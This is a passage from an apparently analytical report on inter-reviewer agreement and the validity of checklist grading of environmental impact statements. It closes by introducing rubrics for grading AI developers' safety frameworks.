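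The raw agreement of 0.88 is more useful than kappa to someone who wants to know how often a second reviewer would change a mark. Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the wind farm reviewers had both failed just one of the six items they split on, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.39. Publishing the whole table is safest, because readers can then calculate either figure.

Many researchers describe kappas with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

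### Grades with an order

Ordinary kappa treats an A against a B as just as bad as an A against an F. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts as the number of grades by which the reviewers differ, so C against D counts as 1 and A against F as 5. Quadratic weights square this number, so A against F counts as 25.

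The choice of weighting changes kappa a lot. In the quarry example, the reviewers agreed on three items (A, B and E) and gave D and C on a fourth. On the fifth, one gave an E and the other marked it "not applicable". Without the fifth item, ordinary kappa is 0.69, linear weighted kappa is 0.86 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.95. Four items are far too few for a real estimate, but the weighting also matters in bigger samples, so readers learn very little from a kappa reported without it.

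Leaving out the fifth item also removed the most serious disagreement, over whether the statement had to cover diesel, explosives and water. If "not applicable" counts as a separate grade, ordinary kappa drops from 0.69 to 0.52. The standard weights also count a disagreement between C and D no more heavily than one between A and B, although only the first can change whether the item passes.

### Many reviewers, and numerical scores

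Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers, with pass-or-fail, letter or number grades, and with missing grades. It estimates expected disagreement from all the reviewers' grades pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's own pass rate. This makes little difference with two reviewers, and alpha is 0.41 for the motorway and 0.19 for the wind farm. Alpha is more useful when, for example, twenty people each grade a few statements from a large set.

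For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread, into three parts:

ICC = document variance / (document variance + reviewer variance + error variance)

Document variance comes from real differences in quality. Reviewer variance arises because some people are consistently stricter than others. Error covers the rest, such as a reviewer being tired one afternoon. If reviewers score statements out of 100 and the three variances are 100, 25 and 75, the ICC is 100 / 200 = 0.5.

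Now suppose that removing the weakest statements from the sample reduces the document variance to 25. The ICC falls to 25 / 125 = 0.2, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. A low ICC can therefore mean either that the reviewing is poor or that the documents are much alike. This ambiguity has caused confusion in the review of grant applications, where one study found a reliability of zero among reviewers of top-quality proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) responded in *When zero may not be zero*, using data from the complete range of submissions to two American organisations to warn against careless use of such figures.

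To calculate an ICC from Lee and Colley's letter grades, a researcher has to turn them into numbers and assume that the step from A to B is the same size as the step from C to D. Weighted kappa requires a similar assumption. Neither suits a scale on which one step separates a pass from a fail.

### What "substantial" meant at Manchester

Lee and colleagues called the agreement between their test reviewers "substantial" and wrote that, with a little practice, people should be able to review statements "quickly, accurately and reproducibly". They also reported substantial agreement for a related package, which Julia Bonde and Joanne Simpson developed in 1998 for environmental appraisals of land-use plans.

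The 1999 paper gives no coefficient, so "substantial" doesn't necessarily mean a kappa above 0.6, as it does in Landis and Koch's labels. Its description of the tests doesn't include the number of statements the pairs graded or any of their separate grades. "Substantial" could fairly describe either of the invented examples above, even the one with a kappa of 0.18, since the graders in it agreed on 44 of 50 items.

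The tests probably also made the package look more reliable than it was. Rewording criteria after a disagreement is a good way to improve a checklist, but a fair test of the final wording needs new reviewers and new statements. People who work together on a grading scheme also come to share unwritten views on what counts as a "minor" omission. However, Lee and colleagues say that the testing was extensive and took place both inside and outside their centre.

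Reviewers agreed most on the broader grades, which makes sense because a reviewer who is harsh about waste and lenient about noise may give the same overall grade as a colleague who does the opposite. A less reassuring explanation is that if most statements deserve a C or a D, reviewers will use few of the six letters for the overall grade and will often agree by chance.

Lee and colleagues also report that two studies of different samples of early UK statements got very similar results, with about two thirds unsatisfactory. This suggests that the reviewers in the two studies were about equally strict. But equally strict reviewers can still fail different statements. If two reviewers each fail 20 of the same 30, they may agree on as few as ten.

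Some disagreement arises because reviewers read different documents, and it would disappear if they knew which ones to read. In a trial of the package for land-use plans, nine appraisal reports each received two sets of grades, one for the report alone and one that also took account of the plan and related documents. When the other documents were counted, the grade for describing the plan and its environment rose in all nine cases, in three of them from F to C, and the overall grade rose in five. Two equally strict reviewers could therefore be three grades apart on the description if only one of them had read the other documents.

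### Fifty statements and one reviewer

The Estonian study mentioned earlier consisted of a survey and two experiments. In the survey, a single reviewer used the European Commission's checklist to grade 50 randomly chosen statements from 2001 to 2005 (Peterson, 2010, *Drivers of Effectiveness of Environmental Assessment*, doctoral thesis, Tallinn University). The reviewer gave 34 of them (68%) a satisfactory overall grade of A, B or C.

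The answers to individual questions were much worse.

| Section of the checklist | Number of questions | Answers graded D or E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the project | 49 | 66.5% |
| Alternatives | 5 | 62.5% |
| Environment likely to be affected | 22 | 34.9% |
| Likely significant effects | 38 | 55.2% |
| Measures to reduce harm | 10 | 64.4% |
| Non-technical summary | 7 | 50.0% |
| Quality of presentation | 12 | 27.6% |

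The project descriptions scored badly mainly because they were vague about the plan and its timetable. Measures to reduce harm were often vague and lacked a strong commitment from the developer to carry them out. The statements usually considered no alternative to the developer's project except doing nothing.

If every question had applied to every statement, 54% of answers would have been a D or an E. The true figure depends on how many questions the reviewer considered irrelevant, but it is hard to reconcile with 68% of statements passing. In the project description, 48% of answers got an E, although a single E was enough to fail a section in the Commission's example.

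The reviewer must have decided that many of the gaps didn't matter much for the project in question. That may have been right, since a missing timetable is rarely a reason to reject a whole statement. But the overall result then depended heavily on a judgement about which gaps were important, and the survey doesn't show whether anyone else would have agreed. Peterson warns that a statement should not pass if any key information is incomplete, but the checklist lets the reviewer decide what is key.

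A slightly stricter reviewer could have passed far fewer statements. More than half of the 50 were only "just satisfactory", according to the abstract of Peterson's journal article, so at least 26 got a C and at most eight got an A or a B. If a second reviewer had marked every statement one grade lower, the share passing would have fallen from 68% to 16% or less. That is an extreme case, but in the experiments reviewers often differed by one grade.

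The survey's reviewer also disagreed with the Estonian authorities, who had already approved all 50 statements. The reviewer failed 16 of them. The two may have applied different standards, because Estonia had not fully adopted the EU's rules on environmental assessment for most of the period.

### One statement and many reviewers

In Peterson's first experiment, 24 people separately graded the same statement with the Commission's checklist. They found most fault with the description of the project, followed by the sections on likely effects and on measures to reduce harm. On effects, they often complained that the statement included little or nothing about cumulative impacts, which build up over time or in combination with other projects. The single reviewer had found largely the same pattern across the 50 statements.

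As a group, the reviewers identified familiar weaknesses, which can help an authority see which sections need better guidance. But Peterson concluded from the experiments that individual reviewers' results varied widely and that the assessment was highly subjective.

The second experiment shows how much overall grades varied. It compared 15 people working alone with five groups of three, again on a single statement.

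| Overall grade | Individuals | Groups of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| **Share that passed the statement** | **60%** | **80%** |

Fifteen reviewers form 105 possible pairs. Both reviewers gave a C in 28 pairs and a D in 15, so two reviewers picked at random would give the same grade 41% of the time (43 of 105 pairs). If B and C count as passes and D as a fail, both passed the statement in 36 pairs and both failed it in 15, so they would agree on pass or fail 49% of the time.

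An authority that asked two of these reviewers whether the statement was good enough would therefore have got conflicting answers about half the time, as often as by chance. The reviewers did largely agree that the statement was borderline. Fourteen of the 15 chose C or D, the grades on either side of the pass mark, and 94% of pairs were within one grade of each other.

The same 15 grades therefore yield agreement figures of 94%, 49% and 41%. The 94% would be relevant to a researcher interested in average quality, but the 49% matters more to a planning officer who has to accept the statement or send it back.

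The 49% figure wouldn't hold for every statement, since reviewers would presumably have little trouble agreeing on an excellent or dreadful one. But borderline statements are common, as more than half of those in the survey got a C.

### Why one statement gives no useful kappa

The 41% can't be corrected for chance with only one document. The correction depends on how often the reviewers use each grade, and the only evidence on that is the same 15 grades that produced the 41%.

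The formulas still produce a number for a single statement. Joseph Fleiss's version of kappa, which allows for many reviewers, gives −1/14, or about −0.07, for the 15 individuals. Unless all the grades are identical, this result depends only on the number of reviewers, so it would be the same if 14 of them had chosen a C and one a D, or if they had scattered their grades from A to E. Krippendorff's alpha is zero whenever the grades for a single statement differ. An ICC depends on variance between documents, and a single statement has none, which makes it the extreme case of the narrow range that Erosheva and colleagues discuss.

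A kappa can be calculated from reviewers' answers to the detailed questions about a single statement, as in the motorway example with its 50 items. It would show whether reviewers found the same gaps, but not whether they could tell a good statement from a bad one. Testing that requires several reviewers to grade a range of statements separately. The 24 reviewers' answers to the Commission's questions could in principle have been used for the first kind of calculation but not the second.

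### Were groups stricter?

The groups in Peterson's experiment graded several sections lower than the individuals did and were more critical of details. Yet a larger share of groups than individuals gave the statement a passing grade overall. According to the abstract, group assessment was "more critical", which is true of the details but not of the overall grades.

The two results can both be true. Three people with different training will notice more gaps than one person, and the reviewers said that a complex project with emissions to air and water needed more expertise than any of them had alone. They said they often changed their minds during discussion. A group may then decide that most of the gaps aren't vital to the decision, which on the Commission's scale leads to a C. Peterson also mentions group polarisation, the tendency of groups to move further in the direction that most members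 already favour.

Simple voting could also explain the overall result. Peterson's account suggests that the 15 individuals later formed the five groups. If so, and if each group had skipped the discussion and taken a majority vote on pass or fail, a random division of nine people in favour and six against would produce exactly four passes and one fail 35% of the time. Five passes would be impossible, because at least one group would contain two or more of the six opponents.

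Five groups are also too few to show whether groups agree with each other better than individuals do. Four groups gave a C and one gave a D, so six of the ten pairs of groups agreed, or 60%. Agreement would have been 40% if one more group had given a D, and 100% if the group that gave a D had given a C.

Kamijo and Huang (2019), in *Determinants of the EIA Report Quality for Development Cooperation Projects*, tested Peterson's data and found no significant difference between individuals and groups. The p-value was 0.58, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. But the experiment was unlikely to find a significant difference, because even if all five groups had given a C, the same test would have produced a p-value of about 0.19, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

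They cite this result to explain why they used only one reviewer for their own study, but it gives that choice little support. The test measures whether groups are stricter or more lenient than individuals on average. The risk of relying on one reviewer is that individuals differ from each other, and these clearly did, since nine passed the statement and six failed it.

Peterson proposed that Estonia consider setting up regional groups to assess statements instead of leaving the task to individuals. Expertise is a fairly good reason to do this. It is an open question whether a group's grade would be more repeatable than an individual's, although averaging several independent reviewers' scores generally improves reliability.

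### A larger experiment

*A critical review of checklist-based evaluation of environmental impact statements* (Põder and Lukki, 2011) used 41 evaluators, whose grades differed by two letters in about 25% of outcomes. Tõnis Põder had supervised Peterson's thesis, so both experiments come from the same small research community in Estonia. Põder and Lukki also criticised what such checklists cover, arguing that judging whether information is reliable takes different skills from judging whether it is complete.

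On Lee and Colley's scale, a difference of two letters can separate a statement with only minor omissions (B) from an unsatisfactory one (D). Among Peterson's 15 individuals, only 6% of pairs were two grades apart, and all of those pairs included the one person who gave a B. The later experiment makes it harder to believe that reviewers differ only slightly around the pass mark, as Peterson's alone might suggest. The comparison is rough, though, because the 6% concerns overall grades for a single statement.

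The 25% that Põder and Lukki found is not corrected for chance, so it doesn't show by itself how much better than chance their evaluators did. Two people who chose grades from A to F by rolling dice would be exactly two grades apart 22% of the time, which is close to 25%. They would also be three or more grades apart a third of the time and give the same grade only a sixth of the time. Comparing the evaluators with chance therefore also requires knowing how often they differed by three or more grades and how often they gave the same grade.

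If the only question is whether a statement passes, a two-grade difference between reviewers matters only when it crosses the pass mark, which lies between C and D. An A and a C are both passes, but a B and a D, or a C and an E, give opposite results. An agreement study is therefore most useful to an authority if it reports how often reviewers fell on opposite sides of the pass mark, as well as how far apart their grades were.

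### How reconciled grades hide disagreement

Most studies of environmental statements were designed to measure the quality of the statements, not the reliability of the reviewers. When a study uses two reviewers, they usually reconcile their grades, as Lee and Colley advised. The study then reports only the agreed grades, so readers cannot tell how often the reviewers initially disagreed.

In the motorway example, the reviewers disagreed on 12 of 50 items. They would publish 30 passes (60%) if they always settled on the stricter grade, and 42 (84%) if they always settled on the more lenient one. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell that the other was possible. For the wind farm, the range is smaller, from 86% to 98%, although kappa was much lower.

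Discussion can improve a grade. When one reviewer of the quarry statement pointed to the lorry figures in the traffic chapter, the other learned something relevant about the quarry's output. But people also give way because a colleague is more senior, more stubborn or less pressed for time. The final sheet doesn't show why a reviewer changed a grade. Software engineering researchers have a similar custom when they assess the quality of published experiments, and Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues (2012), in *Three Empirical Studies on the Agreement of Reviewers about the Quality*, noted that there was little empirical evidence on how well it works.

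Some studies use two reviewers only at the start. Sandham, Huysamen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Environmental Impact Assessment report quality in South African national parks*, applied an adapted Lee and Colley package to 24 reports. Two reviewers graded two of the reports separately, compared their results and reached a consensus. A single reviewer then graded the other 22. The paper reports the initial differences more openly than many do. There were several small ones on the sub-categories, fewer on the categories, minimal ones on the review areas and none on the overall grades.

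The adapted package kept all 52 of the original sub-categories and added more, so the two reviewers compared over a hundred pairs of sub-category grades. "Several small differences" among that many would be very good, which is encouraging, but the paper gives no count. The finding of no differences at the top level rests on only two reports. The study's overall grades were six As, 14 Bs, two Cs and two Ds. Two people assigning grades at random in those proportions would agree on any one report 42% of the time, and on both reports 17% of the time.

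Comparing reviewers' grades on two reports is better seen as training than as a test of reliability. It can reveal that one reviewer misunderstood a criterion, but not whether the remaining reviewer was still applying the agreed standard by the twentieth report, or would have agreed with a colleague on the two reports that got a D.

Kamijo and Huang used a single reviewer, a certified professional engineer, who graded 160 reports on development projects that Japan's aid agency had supported. They argue that Lee and Colley ask for two reviewers when the aim is to decide whether a report is acceptable as a planning document. To limit bias, Kamijo and Huang chose the reports at random, reviewed as many as they could, kept the same reviewer throughout and used statistical tests.

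Keeping the same reviewer helps with comparisons. Someone who is always a little too strict can still detect whether reports improved between 2001 and 2016, because the strictness affects every year alike. But that reviewer will underestimate the share of satisfactory reports every year. Keeping the same reviewer also doesn't correct for standards that drift, or for an engineer who judges a chapter on engineering more harshly than one on public consultation. Random sampling and a larger sample make the results more representative of the agency's reports, but they don't change the reviewer's standards, and a statistical test on one person's grades can't detect that person's bias.

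When two people do grade every document, they can publish both original sheets next to the agreed one with almost no extra work. Readers could then calculate raw agreement and kappa, see which criteria the reviewers disagreed on, and check whether one reviewer's grades were adopted in most disputes. But the original sheets show only how reliable each reviewer was alone. To find out how repeatable the agreed grade is, a second pair has to review the same statements without seeing the first pair's results. Peterson's study of five groups was a small experiment of this kind, on a single statement.

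## What the environmental grades missed

Reviewers often disagreed about individual statements, but grades for whole samples showed trends. Lee and colleagues compiled studies that applied their package to statements from different years. In the UK, the share of unsatisfactory statements fell from about two thirds in 1988/89 to about two fifths in 1990/91. Irish statements started worse than British ones, but by 1991/92 about 60% were satisfactory in both countries.

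A 1996 study for the European Commission graded environmental impact statements from Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the UK. The share graded satisfactory rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. Kamijo and Huang put the sample at 112 statements. If half came from each period, chance alone would produce a change this large only two or three times in a hundred. But the sample averages only about 14 statements per country, too few to say much about any one country.

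Later samples are less encouraging. *A systematic quality assessment of Environmental Impact Statements* (Anifowose, Lawler and colleagues, 2016) graded 19 statements for Nigerian oil and gas projects from 1998 to 2008. It found 47% unsatisfactory and no significant improvement over time, though a sample that small could have revealed only a large improvement. *Assessing the quality of the ecological component of English Environmental Statements* (Drayson, Wood and Thompson) scored the ecology chapters of 112 statements from 2000 to 2011. Scores improved over time, but the year explained less than 8% of the variation.

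Part of any improvement may come from consultants learning what reviewers look for. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers use the package to find and correct deficiencies in their own drafts. A consultant who notices that a draft doesn't describe the site's drainage could raise the grade either by commissioning a proper survey or by adding a paragraph of generalities.

### Better at describing than predicting

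The studies that Lee and colleagues summarise also found that the same parts of a statement tend to be weak. Descriptions of the project and its surroundings scored better than average, perhaps because consultants are familiar with these tasks, but their grades fell when a criterion required numbers, such as quantities of waste. Presentation also scored well once consultants understood what readers needed, although subtler faults such as concealed bias persisted.

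The weakest parts were choosing which impacts to study, predicting them and judging their significance. Lee and colleagues say these tasks "lie at the heart of the impact assessment process". Alternatives and mitigation (measures to reduce harm) were often unsatisfactory too. Many developers had already chosen the site and design when they started the assessment. Others failed to identify useful mitigation measures or to commit to carrying them out.

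In Nigeria, Anifowose and colleagues likewise found that project description and communication were strong and impact prediction was weak. They also found that the Manchester package's criteria barely mention what happens when a project closes, beyond asking for the length of the decommissioning phase "where appropriate". Abandoned oil facilities had caused serious pollution in Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta, so after a trial on three statements the researchers added a fifth review area on decommissioning. This was one of the areas where the statements most needed improvement, so a reviewer using the original package could have given them better grades.

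### Põder and Lukki's objection

In Põder and Lukki's study, 41 evaluators often disagreed by two letter grades. Põder and Lukki also argued that the two main checklists, Lee and Colley's and the European Commission's, neglect the quality of information, uncertainty, alternatives and public participation. Impact statements that are weak on these points therefore get better grades than they deserve.

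Read literally, the objection is too strong, because both checklists have items on all four topics.

| Topic | Lee and Colley | On Lee and Colley's essential list? | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of information | Items on data, baseline methods and prediction methods | Data and baseline methods, but not prediction methods | Questions on whether survey methods were appropriate and whether evidence supports the conclusions |
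| Uncertainty | Mentioned in 5 of 52 sub-categories | 2 of the 5 | Mentioned in 6 of 143 questions |
| Alternatives | 3 sub-categories | None at first, 2 once the 1997 directive took effect | 5 questions, in a section of their own |
| Public participation | 2 sub-categories | No | 2 questions |

The objection is more convincing as a complaint about how the grades are weighted. Suppose the company behind the limestone quarry looked at no other site or design and never contacted the villagers, but its statement earns a B on everything else. A reviewer using Lee and Colley's package would give an F to all three items on alternatives and to both on public participation. The alternatives category would fail. Scoping, the choice of which impacts to study, would probably fail too, because it includes contact with the public. But alternatives share a review area with two categories on mitigation,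 which both got a B, so that area might get a C. Scoping is one of five categories in its area, which might get a B or a C. The reviewer could then reasonably give the whole statement a C, or even a B.

This statement would also meet the legal minimum under the original rules. Once the European directive of 1997 took effect, which was due by March 1999, the statement would fail because of how it handled alternatives. The lack of any conversation with the villagers would still not make it fail.

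In the Estonian survey, Peterson's reviewer failed most of the answers about alternatives but passed about two thirds of the statements. The instructions leave it to reviewers to decide how much alternatives should count. The Commission gives alternatives their own section, so they would count for a lot if reviewers weighted each section equally, but very little if they weighted each question equally, because few of the questions are about alternatives.

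By contrast, Kamijo and Huang found that alternatives and public involvement determined the overall grade in their 160 reports on Japanese-funded development projects. They used statistical tests and a decision-tree analysis, which looks for the factors that best separate good reports from bad ones. They concluded that to be satisfactory overall, a report needed at least a C on alternatives, along with public involvement both when the assessment's scope was set and when the draft was ready. If they are right, a reviewer can use Lee and Colley's package without overlooking either topic.

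But the same engineer graded the parts and the whole, and may have considered these topics especially important. The kind of project could also explain the finding. Japan's aid agency requires alternatives and public involvement for large projects and only recommends them for small ones, and large projects may get better reports for other reasons, such as bigger budgets. The study does show that a reviewer using the package can give these topics a lot of weight, though Peterson's reviewer apparently gave them less.

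### Uncertainty and public participation

EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note by the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions studies showing that impact assessment reports tend not to express uncertainty about their predictions. Practitioners may be unaware of the uncertainty, or they may want to appear confident and avoid being challenged.

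The checklists discourage this only mildly. Lee and Colley ask for predictions in measurable quantities "with ranges and/or confidence limits as appropriate", but this item isn't essential. Two essential items, on baseline conditions and the non-technical summary, mention uncertainty as one requirement among several, so a reviewer could easily give a C to a statement that ignored it. Some of the Commission's questions are only about uncertainty, such as whether the developer explains any uncertainty about the effect of mitigation. For the quarry, a sentence saying that the tree screen may grow more slowly than expected would probably be enough for a yes.

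A reviewer can't use either checklist to judge whether the stated uncertainty is the right size. Suppose the quarry's consultants predict noise of 48 to 56 decibels at the nearest house and say they are 90% confident. That is a better prediction than "about 52 decibels", and it would earn a better grade under Lee and Colley's criteria. But the consultants may be overconfident. To find out, someone would have to collect many such ranges and check whether about nine in ten contained the noise later measured. A reviewer can't do this with a single statement read before construction.

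Public participation presents a different problem because much of it takes place after the developer has written the statement. In the process that the European Commission describes, the authority checks that the information is adequate, and then the public and official bodies comment on it. A reviewer can see whether the consultants talked to people early on and reported their views, but not whether anyone listened to the later comments. The Commission's two questions concern only the early stage, and neither covers whether people's comments changed the study. A developer could hold well-attended meetings, summarise every complaint accurately, change nothing and still deserve a yes to both.

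### Did the predictions come true?

An audit compares the predictions in a statement with what happened after the project was built. Audits are the most direct way to learn whether statements were right, but there are few of them. The largest in the UK is *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000). It checked 865 predictions from the statements for 28 projects with planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents.

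| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 | Share of the 488 that could be checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% | 79% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% | 21% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% | – |

They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. This is reassuring, because a checklist is particularly bad at catching impacts the consultants never thought of. EIANZ also says that assessments rarely miss an impact altogether, although they often overpredict or underpredict impacts.

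The 79% is harder to interpret because it covers only the predictions that could be checked. Across all 865, the figure would be 44% if every unchecked prediction was wrong and 88% if every one was right. Predictions couldn't be checked mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the effects take years to appear. The vague predictions probably aren't a random sample, because consultants have most reason to be vague when they don't know what will happen or when the truth would be unwelcome.

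Some of the accurate predictions may have been easy to make. A consultant who writes that a quarry won't affect a river ten kilometres away will almost certainly be right, but the prediction takes no expertise. An audit could allow for this by comparing the consultants' accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting no noticeable change. Without that comparison, a high percentage of accurate predictions means little, just as a high rate of agreement between reviewers means little until we know how often they would agree by chance.

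Paul Culhane's research on American statements in the 1980s suggests that vagueness was a problem there too. In his audit of 29 statements, fewer than a third of the impacts came unambiguously close to the forecasts, though few forecasts were plainly wrong. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, cite Culhane's work and a later survey as evidence that specialists rely heavily on professional judgement and that their predictions are often too vague to validate. Consultants who used mathematical models often gave too little information about the assumptions for readers to trace the errors.

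Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian statements, published in 1991, considered only predictions that were quantified, testable and critical to the assessment. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would mean that the impact matched the prediction. Accuracy averaged 33% when the impact was worse than predicted and 53% otherwise. These figures measure how close the predictions came, not how many were correct, so the 44% can't be compared directly with the British 79%. But Buckley's standard was more demanding, because a specific forecast such as "50 tonnes of dust" is easier to get wrong than a vague one such as "some dust".

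A consultant who wants a good record in an audit therefore has an incentive to write vague predictions such as "some dust". A grading scheme could correct for this by marking down predictions that nobody can check, and Lee and Colley's item on measurable quantities partly does this. A risk report for an AI model would have the same problem. Nobody can later show that a rating of "low" was wrong unless the developer defines it, for instance as an annual probability or by listing events that would contradict it.

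### Did statements with better grades predict better?

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests whether statements with better grades made more accurate predictions. This is a serious gap for a method that researchers have used in so many countries, because an A statement may be no more likely to be right than a D statement, just easier to read.

Gray's doctoral thesis, *Environmental Impact Assessment in the Forest Sector of Great Britain* (2001), both graded 89 environmental statements for tree-planting schemes and compared some predictions with the results on the ground. The statements were of poor quality overall. The comparison covered landscape impacts in three schemes and employment impacts in three, with one scheme in both groups. Five schemes are far too few to show whether better-graded statements contain more accurate predictions.

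Gray could also audit only statements that described the original conditions adequately. Any audit has this limit, because if consultants never counted the birds at a site, nobody can later tell whether the project reduced their number. The audit therefore leaves out the worst statements and compares good ones with fairly good ones, which makes any link between grades and accuracy harder to detect.

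As a first test, reviewers who hadn't seen the audit could have graded the statements for the 28 British projects, and someone could then have compared each grade with the share of that statement's predictions that came true. With 28 statements, a correlation would need to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the test might have missed a weak link. Disagreement among the reviewers would have made a link even harder to detect. A fairer test would also count the share of predictions specific enough to check, because a grade should reflect that too.

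A few comparisons across samples are possible, but they provide little evidence about whether grades are related to accuracy. Many British statements got poor grades in the early 1990s, while most of the predictions that Wood and colleagues could check were about right. Because the statements, years and standards differed, these results could fit either a weak link between grades and accuracy or a strong one.

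The Drayson and colleagues study shows why a link isn't guaranteed. Their checklist had 47 questions, such as whether the ecology chapter gave the size of the development and mentioned any limits of the surveys. A chapter's score was:

score = (questions fully answered + half of those partly answered) / relevant questions

A chapter that fully answered 12 of 40 relevant questions and partly answered 14 would score (12 + 7) / 40, or about 0.48. The actual average was below 0.5. Few chapters gave the significance of every impact they identified, and many didn't mention whether the consultants had obtained records from the local wildlife records centre. Some consultants may have used the records without saying so, in which case the score would be low because of an omission in the text, even if the survey work was good.

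Drayson and colleagues say they used the provision of information as a proxy for quality. The three factors that best explained the scores were the length of the chapter, the type of consultancy and whether the consultants had used their profession's guidelines. Longer chapters may result from more thorough fieldwork, but they also have more room to answer 47 questions. The newt survey carried out in December would satisfy a question about whether the chapter reports a survey, and adding three pages on the consultants' equipment would raise the score further.

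### Did better statements lead to better decisions?

A grade might still be useful if statements with better grades led to better decisions. Grades mostly measure what Barry Sadler's 1996 international study called procedural effectiveness, which is whether an assessment follows the rules and principles. The study separated this from substantive effectiveness, which is whether the assessment achieves its purpose.

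The evidence on the second is mixed. Ortolano and Shepherd concluded that assessments had far less influence than their original supporters had hoped. The most common benefit was a list of measures to reduce harm. Assessments less often changed a project's size or location, because they often began after the important decisions had been made, and in some cases after construction had started. Few countries required developers to carry out the measures, and few researchers had checked whether they did. For the quarry, the assessment might lead to a wheel wash for the lorries and an earth bank to block the noise, but it probably wouldn't move the quarry to a different hillside.

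Some assessments achieved more. Ortolano and Shepherd cite a Dutch evaluation that found positive effects, including better locations for projects and the withdrawal of unsound ones. They add that some developers may never propose a harmful project because they expect it to fare badly in an assessment, though this effect is hard to measure. *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, by Jones, Wood and Dipper, found mixed performance across 40 case studies, but the people involved overwhelmingly thought that the process had been beneficial. Their opinion is useful evidence, although people who have spent months on an assessment may be reluctant to say that it achieved little.

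These findings concern whether assessment has any influence. Kamijo and Huang address whether better statements have more, citing studies from Germany and Zimbabwe to argue that a good report is likely to have a positive effect on mitigation. They also cite Finnish research in which the quality of reports depended on the reviewers' knowledge and expertise. Together these studies suggest, plausibly, that expert review improves the report and that a better report leads to stronger measures. But large projects tend to have better statements, at least in the UK, and they also attract more attention from officials and opponents. That attention could produce the stronger measures even if the statement made no difference.

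Projects with poor statements still won approval. All 112 projects in the English ecology study received planning permission, as did the 16 Estonian projects whose statements Peterson's reviewer failed. But neither sample can show how much the statement affected the decision, because both left out projects that the authorities refused. Statements for refused projects may have been even worse. Measuring the effect would require grading statements for approved, altered and refused projects, and comparing projects of similar size and controversy.

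Ortolano and Shepherd describe a case in which a bad assessment seems to have helped produce a good outcome. Consultants for a proposed dam on the Liwu River in Taiwan gave the loss of scenery a numerical rating, and opponents ridiculed them for putting a number on a treasured landscape. After a second, independent assessment and a new look at the dam's economics, the authorities stopped the project and made the area a national park. The first assessment influenced the decision partly by giving critics something specific to attack. A reviewer might have been right to give it a low grade, but that grade would have been a poor indicator of its effect on the decision.

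### Sufficiency and truth

Supporters of the review packages can reply that most of this criticism, including the complaint that grades don't measure accuracy, faults the packages for not doing something they were never meant to do. The European Commission defines review as establishing whether a statement is adequate for the authority to use in its decision, and adds that the decision will usually involve other information too. Lee and Colley had the same limited aim and left deeper investigation to specialists.

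The reply is sound if other people check the facts. In the planning process, public bodies, local residents and opponents all comment after the developer submits the statement. A local naturalist may well point out that December is the wrong month to look for newts. The reviewer's job is then to make sure the statement gives the month of the survey, so someone can object. A grade for completeness helps with this because an incomplete statement is hard to criticise.

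It works less well when nobody follows up. Drayson and colleagues chose approved projects so that any weakness they found had survived the planning process. The average score was below 0.5, so many weaknesses had survived. The people responsible for later checks either missed them or didn't consider them important enough to fix.

Sufficiency also can't be fully separated from truth. Lee and Colley's test is whether the statement lets a decision-maker reach an informed decision. An officer who approves filling a pond because of a worthless survey hasn't made an informed decision, even if the statement contains plenty of information. To judge the information sufficient, a reviewer has to assume it is at least roughly right or know enough to tell whether it is.

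Researchers have sometimes used the grades for more than their original purpose. Kamijo and Huang define the quality of a report as the accuracy and suitability of its information, and measure it with Lee and Colley's package. Their grades may be informative about suitability, but they can't show how accurate the 160 reports were, because nobody compared the predictions with the results.

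## Existing scoring schemes for AI safety documents

Several groups now score AI developers' safety publications against fixed criteria, but none of the main schemes was designed for safety cases or risk reports. The graders assess safety frameworks, test results in system cards, or a company's whole record. Like reviewers of environmental statements, they mostly check whether an item is present. Only one group seems to have published a kappa.

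### Letter grades for safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed seven criteria for grading safety frameworks, divided into 21 indicators. Only four companies had published such a framework at the time.

| Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
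| Robustness | Whether it would cope with new risks and failed safeguards | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | Whether the company can do what it promises | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | Whether staff are likely to follow it | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have the means to carry it out | Access to resources, autonomy |
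| Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear and complete enough to grade | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether outsiders check the framework and its use | Expert review, implementation audits |

To grade credibility, a grader has to judge whether a framework is sound, meaning that logic and evidence connect the company's threat models, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. Following current best practice isn't enough. A framework that matched those of all the company's competitors would still deserve a low grade if the only safe policy were to train no advanced models until someone could formally verify their safety. Lee and Colley steered their reviewers away from judgements like this.

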